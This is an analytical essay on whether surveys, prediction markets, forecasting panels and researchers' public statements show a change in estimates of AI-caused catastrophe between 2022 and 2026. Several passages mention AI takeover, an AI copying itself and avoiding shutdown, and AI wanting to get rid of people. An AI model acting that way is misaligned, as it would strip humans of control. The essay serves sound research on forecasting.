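In 2023 Screwtape asked how likely it was that "the human race will make it to 2100" without a catastrophe that wipes out more than 90% of humanity. A high answer was therefore optimistic, although the heading, "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", suggested the opposite. The 2022 results have the same heading, and he treated the questions from both years as equivalent. In 2024 he fixed the mismatch by asking how likely it was that humanity would *not* make it.

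The medians he published were 70% in 2022, 65% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Subtracting the 2022 and 2023 answers from 100% gives risks of 30% and 35%, so the risks in the table hardly change. Anyone who plotted the published medians without reading the questions would wrongly conclude that LessWrong users' estimate of the risk had more than halved between 2023 and 2024.

Some people in 2023 probably followed the heading and gave the chance of catastrophe instead of the chance of avoiding it. Suppose respondents' true mean estimate of the risk that year was 38.7%, the same as in 2024. If everyone had read the question correctly, the mean chance of avoiding catastrophe would have been 61.3%. About one respondent in six answering the wrong way round would have been enough to lower it to the actual figure of 57.6%. The 2024 wording may have confused people too, since it contains both "not" and "without",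 and one reader asked for a version with no negatives.

Even if nobody misread the question, the 3.7-point fall in the mean could easily be chance. It is about 1.5 standard errors, a gap that would appear about one time in seven if opinion had stayed the same. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about one, or from a fall of about five to a rise of about five if one in six people misread the 2023 question. A small increase in worry is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

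The question does not mention AI, so a fall in fear of nuclear war or pandemics could hide a rise in fear of AI. It also leaves out any future in which AI takes control but most people survive, so someone who expects that outcome could truthfully give a low answer.

In the comments on Grace (2023), a post about the 2022 ESPAI results, one reader predicted that LessWrong users would be more pessimistic than machine-learning researchers. Another replied that a poll of LessWrong users had found "about 50%", but did not give the question's wording. That figure cannot be compared with the 30% or 35% in the table, because the polls may have asked about different events and reached different users.

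Screwtape also asks when the singularity will occur, the point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The median answer was 2043 in 2022, after he removed a few impossible or extremely distant dates, and 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in ESPAI brought their date for HLMI forward by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. LessWrong respondents seem to have made their large revision earlier, since three-quarters of those who answered in 2016 gave a date later than 2043. But the 2016 survey had more than sixteen times as many respondents, so part of that revision may be due to changes in who answered.

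### Who answers an open survey

Anyone who sees the link can take the LessWrong survey, so it has no response rate. *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited people who never post, people who mainly read related blogs, and fans of Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. About three-quarters of the 2023 respondents found the link on LessWrong, and 17% on the chat service Discord. In 2024 Screwtape promoted the survey less because he had a busy December, and the number of respondents halved.

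Open surveys mostly reach people who visit often. CEA counted 13,700 logged-in users of the Effective Altruism Forum in the year to September 2023, but only 4,500 in a month, so a survey open for a month will miss many occasional readers. On LessWrong, about 40% of respondents each year say they have read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. More than a quarter of the 2024 respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which Screwtape called an obvious selection effect.

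An open poll may count someone twice. One user voted on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in a poll about how AI risk depends on when AGI arrives, then realised that the two sites were showing the same poll.

ChatGPT could have shifted the forum's average if news about AI drew in newcomers who were more worried than the regulars. Regulars may also have left because they were tired of the subject. When Screwtape asked in 2023 for the best and the worst thing about LessWrong, "AI content" was a common answer to both questions.

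The surveys contain some evidence on whether this happened:

| Survey | Had taken an earlier survey | Median time in the community | Work or study in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25% | 5 years | 18% |
| 2023 | 31% | 5 years | 16% |
| 2024 | 52% | 5 years | 15% |

The median time in the community was five years in every survey, and a wave of newcomers would probably have lowered it. People who had joined within the past year made up about 11% of respondents in 2022 and 10% in 2024. Even if their estimates differed from everyone else's by 20 points, this change in their share would move the mean by only about 0.2 points. If many newcomers joined but didn't take the survey, they could not have affected its results.

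The share of respondents who had taken an earlier survey changed more, rising from 31% to 52% between 2023 and 2024. If returning respondents gave estimates ten points lower than first-time respondents did, this alone would lower the mean by about two points, more than half of the fall. If they gave higher estimates, the change would have made the fall look smaller than it was.

Screwtape's summaries do not give separate catastrophe estimates for old and new members, but he publishes the individual answers of respondents who agree to it, so anyone could make the comparison. Some people also enter a private key every year, which lets him link their answers across surveys. In *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024), he cut the survey from about 150 questions to fewer than 100 but was reluctant to remove probability questions such as the one on catastrophe, since most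 of them had been in nearly every survey.

### Larger surveys without a comparable series

Rethink Priorities' Effective Altruism Survey and the reader survey of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, reach many more people, but neither seems to have led to a published series of AI catastrophe estimates for 2022 to 2025.

About 40% fewer people took the Effective Altruism Survey in 2024 than in 2022. A reader of the results pointed out that the share of respondents on the centre-left had risen even though their number had fallen by about 300. An average p(doom) could likewise rise without anyone becoming more worried, if unworried members were more likely than worried ones to stop taking the survey.

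ACX has the steadiest turnout. *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports 5,981 participants, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975. Any reader can take the survey, and *Take the 2025 ACX Survey* offered respondents a lottery for five free subscriptions in return for 20 to 30 minutes of questions. For 2024, Alexander released the answers of the 5,500 people who agreed to share them, and he compares some answers across years, such as those about long Covid. With samples this large, repeating a question about AI catastrophe in the same words could reveal a change of less than two points in the mean. The result would not be independent of the LessWrong figures, because almost half of LessWrong's 2022 respondents had also taken that year's ACX survey.

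### Why nobody can win a bet on extinction

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events. If a bet pays 100 when an event happens, its price is usually read as the event's probability in percent. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Both platforms have hosted questions about human extinction, but a daily record of the answers from 2023 to 2025 would be very hard to interpret as evidence of a trend.

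In a prediction market on whether AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2030, a "yes" share pays 1 if it does and a "no" share pays 1 if it does not. A trader cannot profit by holding a "yes" share to the end, however likely she thinks extinction is, because she loses her stake if humanity survives and will not be alive to collect if it goes extinct. If she buys "no" instead, she profits as long as humanity survives.

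Traders who care only about profit will therefore buy "no" and push the price of "yes" down. They stop when they could do better elsewhere. If "yes" costs π, then "no" costs 1 − π and returns 1 after T years. A trader who could earn 4% a year on other bets stops buying when:

π = 1 − 1/1.04^T

This formula does not include her own probability of extinction. A trader who believes the risk is 1% and one who believes it is 60% stop trading at the same price, because all their investments are worthless if everyone dies. That price is 24% at the end of 2023, with seven years left, and 18% two years later. The market would seem to show declining fear of AI even if no trader's opinion had changed. If the price starts below this level, these traders have no reason to correct it.

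Some people still buy "yes". They may want to register an opinion, which costs little in play money, or hope to sell at a higher price after alarming news. The price depends partly on how many people want to make a point and on what traders expect other traders to do. Pessimists can make a real bet by borrowing money from an optimist now and promising to repay a larger sum if humanity survives, but the optimist has to trust them to repay it.

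Metaculus has a similar problem even though no money is at stake. If humanity survives, whoever gave extinction the lowest probability gets the best score, and if it doesn't, nobody is scored. A forecaster who wants points therefore does best by answering close to 0%, whatever she believes. Many probably answer honestly anyway. Questions about smaller disasters, which most forecasters would survive, largely avoid this problem.

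Changes in who participates can also move a community median. Suppose 60 forecasters say 1% and 40 say 10%, so the median is 1%. If a widely shared article then brings in 30 people who all say 10%, the median rises to 10%, although none of the original 100 forecasters has changed their answer. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which keeps the median current but also increases the influence of people who join during a burst of publicity.

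### A market on researchers' opinions

A market on opinions of AI risk can avoid the payout problem. Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* pays according to the mean of that year's surveys, weighted by sample size. Some time after 24 January 2026 it stood at 19%. Its creator had put the average at "around 5-10%", citing the 2022 ESPAI, so the price seems to imply that researchers' estimates had roughly doubled or more.

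The 2022 medians for the two extinction questions were 5% and 10%, but the market pays on a mean, and the 2022 means were 15.7% and 20.5%. A price of 19% therefore falls between the two means of researchers' answers from three years earlier.

The rules make even this figure doubtful. Participants can discuss or vote on which surveys have major flaws, so people who have bet on the outcome help decide which ones count. The market's creator also said he might question random people at a machine-learning conference if nobody else ran a survey. AI Impacts collected no ESPAI answers in 2025, which leaves smaller surveys with different questions. Bettors on Manifold would have to predict both what researchers believed and which of these surveys the participants would accept.

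Some of the bettors are automated. In another Manifold market, on whether the ESPAI median for an extremely bad outcome would rise above 5%, a bot repeatedly bet against a rise when the price was 56%. Its stated reasons were that the median had been 5% in both 2022 and 2023 and that nothing had happened to change it. A price set by such bets adds little information to the old survey results.

### From forum readers to AI researchers

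The LessWrong surveys are the best evidence here on the direction of change. They make it unlikely that fear of global catastrophe rose sharply among the site's committed readers between 2023 and 2024. They cannot show the same for AI researchers, because only 82 respondents in 2023 and 41 in 2024 worked or studied in AI. With groups that small, sampling error could explain any change in the mean of less than about 12 points.

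Those respondents are also unusual among AI researchers because they read LessWrong. In 2024, 24% of all respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said they "sorta" were. Half had spent at least five years in a community that was discussing AI catastrophe long before ChatGPT. If the events of 2023 changed anyone's mind, it was more likely someone new to the arguments. A machine-learning researcher who had never visited the site could have become much more worried without affecting any of these figures.

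## Studies that question the same people more than once

A panel is the most direct way to find out whether people have changed their minds, because it shows whose estimates changed and in which direction. But no published panel seems to have collected AI researchers' estimates of the same catastrophe probability in both 2023 and 2025. The existing studies cover a few months of 2022, two months of 2023, or short periods since the summer of 2025. The forecasters in them hardly changed their estimates after months of argument, and the clearest change among worried experts, in spring 2023, was downwards.

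Panels also need fewer people to detect a small change. Someone who is more pessimistic than average one year will probably be so the next, and subtracting each person's earlier answer removes these lasting differences. If estimates have a standard deviation of σ in both years, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, the standard error of the change in the mean for n people is:

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

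The correlation between the two rounds of answers, ρ, is zero for separate samples. If the answers have a standard deviation of 24 points, roughly that of the ESPAI answers, and ρ is 0.8, a panel of 300 people gives the change in the mean with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two separate samples would need 1,500 people each to match that precision. The 2.1-point rise in the ESPAI mean between 2023 and 2024 was just short of statistical significance, but it would have been significant in such a panel.

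### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

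*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion did not materially move either group towards the other.

Some readers thought the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them while answering dozens of other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he was unprepared to explain to intelligent sceptics why AI was "underhyped".

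The XPT's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could have been an excellent baseline. But the Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have asked the whole group the risk questions again. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) instead checks the short-term forecasts, covering the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

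Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The experts' higher estimates of extinction do not necessarily deserve more trust. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, but specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field.

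The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and individuals' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy gives little guidance so far about whose long-term estimates to believe. The institute also leaves open how participants reacted to being wrong. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance may have become much more worried about AI by 2025, or may have decided that AI's progress in mathematics has little bearing on the risk of extinction. Asking the XPT participants again would be the simplest way to find out.

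### Sceptics and worried experts in spring 2023

The institute questioned some of them again in April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, when it brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

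For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the start and end they estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

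| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so we can't say whether the group became more or less worried. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one changed an answer only to correct a typing error, and one made no change. The lowest answer rose a thousandfold, from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%, with no visible effect on the mean.

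Six of the eleven people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and nobody in the group raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Together these three changes account for 38 of the roughly 51 percentage points that the eleven estimates lost, or about three-quarters of the fall in the mean.

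So the largest change in this study of argument came mostly from the news. The participant who halved their estimate mentioned a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. This participant thought such statements made a slowdown more likely and catastrophe less likely, though many newspaper readers took them as a sign that experts were becoming more frightened. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the events of spring 2023 could lower the estimates of people who were already worried.

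The groups' views did not move closer together, even though members of each could summarise the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side used. The sceptics still thought that killing everyone is very hard and that theory without real examples deserves little weight, while the concerned participants still thought that alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition makes companies careless. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not and 41% that it was complicated.

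### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a good crux might matter with a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She gives some reassuring development a 20% chance. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her present estimate:

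0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If a researcher expects her estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to be higher on average in the future, she should raise it now. By the same logic, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think it has more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%. If a field's p(doom) estimates keep rising year after year, its members are either being repeatedly surprised or failing to take account of what they already expect.

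One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

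Otherwise, the two groups would change their estimates in response to different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both. If machine-learning researchers think similarly, this would help explain why ESPAI respondents moved their date for human-level AI thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023 but did not raise their median estimate of the risk.

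Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information. A change of view could then spread from a few people through a community, and twenty colleagues who changed their minds together would not be twenty independent pieces of evidence.

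The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a broader set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. A sceptic who came to expect the same events four centuries sooner would seem to have adopted the concerned group's view on any question about 2100, even though only the expected timing had changed.

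### A monthly panel since 2025

The institute's newest project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), is much larger and has surveyed its members every month since the summer of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, and members of the public answer too.

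Most of these experts are not AI researchers as ESPAI defines them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who replied in August and September 2025. Of these, 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 were industry professionals. A median for all experts therefore depends more on think-tank staff and economists than on computer scientists.

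Catastrophe was not among the subjects of the first three waves. When readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) brought up risk, the answer was that such questions would come later. They came in the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, which today would be over 800 million people. These are the median expert's probabilities for one related to AI:

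| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one reached the 10% threshold.

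The 10% figure for 2100 is thus conditional on rapid progress. Turning it into an overall risk would require the probability of rapid progress, which the panel's results don't include. The closest figure comes from an early wave, in which the institute asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers of the Effective Altruism Forum objected.

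Repeating only the conditional questions could also miss a real change. Suppose an expert considers only the slow and rapid scenarios, agrees with the median risks in the table (2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid), and puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%. Her estimate of the overall risk by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she later raises the chance of rapid progress to 40%, that estimate rises to 5.2%, but her answers to the conditional questions stay the same.

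The difference between LEAP's 10% and the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT also doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Unlike the XPT figure, LEAP's assumes rapid progress and comes mainly from people who are not AI specialists.

LEAP has not yet measured whether beliefs about catastrophe have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question, which was about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. The institute doesn't seem to have repeated any of the risk questions. Even when it does, the first answers will date from 2026, too late to show how views changed between 2023 and 2025.

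### Three rounds in late 2025

A Delphi study also questions people repeatedly, but to improve their answers. Participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three such rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They included academics, policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

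The results sound far more alarming than LEAP's. Assuming that organisations and governments take no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid AI progress.

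Most of this contrast comes from how the studies define a catastrophe. The Delphi study counted any of these as one: a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher. A closer match is LEAP's question about a "major harm event" that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is of the same order of magnitude as the Delphi figures.

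Changes between Delphi rounds would be weak evidence of a trend, since the rounds took place within months of each other. Experts may also change their estimates because they understand the question better, for example after learning from other people's comments that a very expensive cyberattack would count as catastrophic. The study could become useful for measuring change if its organisers asked the same experts the final version of the questions again in a few years.

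### After an hour of argument

In the survey at Harvard in March 2026, the two rounds were only about an hour apart. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why he thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies face little outside interference.

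*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the mean estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The median rose one answer category, from 40–60% to 60–80%, although 61% of participants did not change their answer. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

The people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates the most, by an average of 12 points, compared with 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates the same and two lowered them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so listeners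 who found much of the talk surprising may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

This may help explain why the sceptics in the 2023 study moved so little. They had already debated AI risk in the XPT, and an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it. But there are other possible reasons. Those sceptics also heard from well-informed opponents for eight weeks, and superforecasters may be harder to persuade than people who choose to attend a talk about extinction.

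AI Impacts presented arguments to a larger group in 2024. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had collected ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, and in September they wrote about showing such arguments to 500 people in what they called "a casual little survey". Like the Harvard survey and Field's experiment with short texts, their survey concerns how people respond to an argument they have just seen.

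Such a response differs from a change of mind over two years. Someone who leaves a lecture with an estimate of 70% may return to 50% within a month, after thinking it over or hearing a good reply. Over two years, a researcher meets dozens of arguments on both sides, uses new models at work and sees how governments behave. Some of these experiences will raise her estimate and others will lower it, and she may not remember which mattered. A study of a single event can't measure their lasting combined effect, which is what we would want to know for 2023 to 2025.

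The 2023 study mixed the two kinds of change. The institute could separate them only by asking participants why they had changed their minds, and people do not always judge this accurately. A control group of another eleven concerned experts, who gave estimates in April and May without joining the debates, would have helped. A similar fall in their estimates would have pointed to the news as the cause.

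### How panels go wrong

The best-known weakness of panels is that people drop out. At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who answered before the event did not answer afterwards. If those 40 had not changed their views, the average rise for all 129 would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The 40 would have had to lower their estimates by 14 points on average to cancel the rise, which seems unlikely given that so few of the others lowered theirs after the talk. But people who found the talk unconvincing may well have left sooner.

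Drop-out is harder to avoid in a long study. Damien Laird, who took part in the XPT, noticed fewer comments and messages from his team as the tournament went on. LEAP had a high response rate in its second wave, with answers from roughly 84% of its experts. But a panel that lost just 2% of its members each month would have only 62% of them left after two years.

Comparing only the people who answered both times prevents dropouts from creating a false trend, but it does not show what happened to the dropouts' views. The organisers can check whether dropouts gave unusual answers in the first wave, but the views of people who gave the same answer may have diverged since. Of two people who said 5% and later stopped replying, one may have decided the subject was silly, while the other may have taken a job in AI safety and no longer had the time.

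Repeated questioning can also change the people being questioned, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who forecasts AI progress every month will probably read more about it than her colleagues do. The sceptics in the 2023 study are an extreme case, because the institute gave them a long series of essays on AI risk to read before the debates began. After a year or two, a panel may no longer represent researchers in general, because its members have been thinking about AI regularly. LEAP's organisers could measure this effect by asking a new group of similar experts the same question and comparing the two groups' answers.

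A researcher who remembers saying 5% last time may say 5% again to appear consistent, or because repeating a number is easier than working it out afresh. A sceptic who has defended a low estimate in front of opponents for weeks might also find it awkward to raise it. Repeating old answers makes opinion look more stable than it is, as does answering in round numbers. At the Harvard event, the pressure was probably to change answers instead. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt they ought to report more worry after the talk, even though the poll was anonymous.

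People remember their earlier answers less well after a longer gap, so asking about catastrophe yearly would probably be better than asking monthly. Organisers must also decide whether to show people their previous answers. This would catch slips like the sceptic's typing error, which matter a lot when some answers have six zeros after the decimal point. But it would also remind people of their old number, which they might then repeat. One compromise is to collect the new estimate first, then show the old one and ask what changed.

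## Public statements by named researchers

Some AI researchers have given public estimates more than once, which lets us compare a few people's views over time, although they were not answering a standard question. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton now expect the danger sooner than they used to, but it is much less clear whether either thinks catastrophe is more likely overall. Almost none of the figures we can trace to a researcher's own words date from 2025, so we cannot tell when between 2023 and 2026 anyone changed their mind.

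### Paul Christiano, 2022 to 2026

Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, has the fullest record of public estimates. In 2022, while discussing a much more pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky, he put the chance of losing control to misaligned AI at about 20%. On a podcast in April 2023, he estimated "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most people dead (TechRadar, *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*), and up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). Some listeners misunderstood him, so he published a list of estimates for different outcomes.

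| Date | Event | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | people lose control to misaligned AI | none | about 20% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover, with many or most people dead | none | 10–20% |
| April 2023 | "doom" | shortly after human-level AI | up to 50% |
| 2023 list | AI takeover | none | 22% |
| 2023 list | most people die | ten years after powerful AI | 20% |
| 2023 list | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | ten years after powerful AI | 46% |
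| September 2026 | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | nearer 10% than 1% |

Christiano's 2023 estimates run from 10% to 50%, mainly because they concern different events. Scott Alexander's essay on the SSC Podcast (2023), from late March, listed him at 10–20%, and TechRadar's headline later used the 50% figure. Anyone compiling p(doom) values from these sources would have concluded that his estimate of the risk had at least doubled within six weeks.

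Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term" because of the recent pace of AI progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months, and recent incidents had convinced him that misbehaving AI agents were more than a theoretical possibility.

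In 2023 he already gave a 46% chance to an irreversibly damaged future, so he was hardly confident of safety then. His 2026 statement added a deadline. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) made the statement sound like a conversion by introducing him as someone who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and "be made safe".

Asked about takeover again in November, Christiano told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These results may have led him to raise his estimate from 4% to about 10% in ten weeks. But his estimate may not have moved much, since 10% is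 only 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%, so 4% would also fit his description. Christiano had also warned in 2023 that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without any new evidence, which is a larger change in odds than going from 4% to 10%.

The November interview gives some idea of how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be. If developers do not slow down, he sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a risk of takeover "significantly more than" 10%. Assuming that a takeover so soon would require superintelligence, the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year is above 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30%. In 2023 he put the risk of takeover at 22% with realistic efforts to prevent it and at about 50% with none. A figure somewhat above 30% falls between those two, so his view of the danger once powerful AI exists may have changed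 little.

### Geoffrey Hinton's shorter horizon

Hinton's interviewer suggested his best-known recent figure, a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, Victoria Derbyshire asked him on BBC Newsnight on 9 September 2026 whether he saw a greater than 10% chance of this. He said that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He might have named a different number if she had asked an open question.

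*"אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, on the Israeli news site Srugim, reports that he had earlier put the existential risk at 10% to 20%, but gives neither the date of that estimate nor the period it covered. The later figure of 10% looks like a slight fall but could equally be a rise, because the 2026 question covered only the death of everyone within ten years.

Hinton was clearer about timing. The Chinese news site iFeng quotes him in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) as saying that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. iFeng takes these periods as the time until a possible catastrophe, whereas Srugim describes a similar change in the time until AI becomes smarter than people. On either reading, someone whose estimate of the total risk stayed at 15% could at first have placed almost none of that risk in the next decade, and later most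 of it.

He gives reasons for both worry and hope. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his worry that AI may "derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody gives it a harmful goal. But Srugim also reports that over the past year he has become a little more hopeful about building AI that cares for people and is basically motivated to protect them. He complains that companies spend far more on making AI smarter than on building this kind of AI.

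### Did Evan Hubinger go from 80% to 10%?

Around 2023 a forum commenter wrote that Evan Hubinger had been "at 80%" about a year earlier. In September 2026 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade", as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports. These two figures do not show that Hubinger became much more optimistic.

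The 80% is second-hand, and the commenter did not say what it was a probability of. Among people who work on alignment, such a figure often refers to any existential catastrophe from AI, with no deadline. Suppose that this is what Hubinger meant, and that he thought half of that risk fell within ten years and that 30% of such early catastrophes would kill everyone within the period. His probability of everyone dying within a decade would then have been:

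0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

That is 12%, which is "greater than 10%". He could have held the same beliefs in both years. The factors of 0.5 and 0.3 are invented, but a gap of this kind between the probabilities of different events is realistic. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher gave a 25% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment, both by 2100. If a journalist reported the 85% one year and the 25% in a later year, the researcher's estimate would appear to have fallen by 60 percentage points even if their beliefs had not changed.

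">10%" is also a lower bound. Showing that Hubinger's estimate had fallen would require an upper bound on his current probability for the event the 80% referred to, and his post does not give one. People who believe 80% rarely write "more than 10%", but he was backing up a former colleague's claim that staff take the danger seriously, and any alarming number would have supported that claim.

His estimate may really have fallen a lot if the 80% meant extinction within a few years. Asking him both questions now and tracing the older figure to his own words would help show whether it did.

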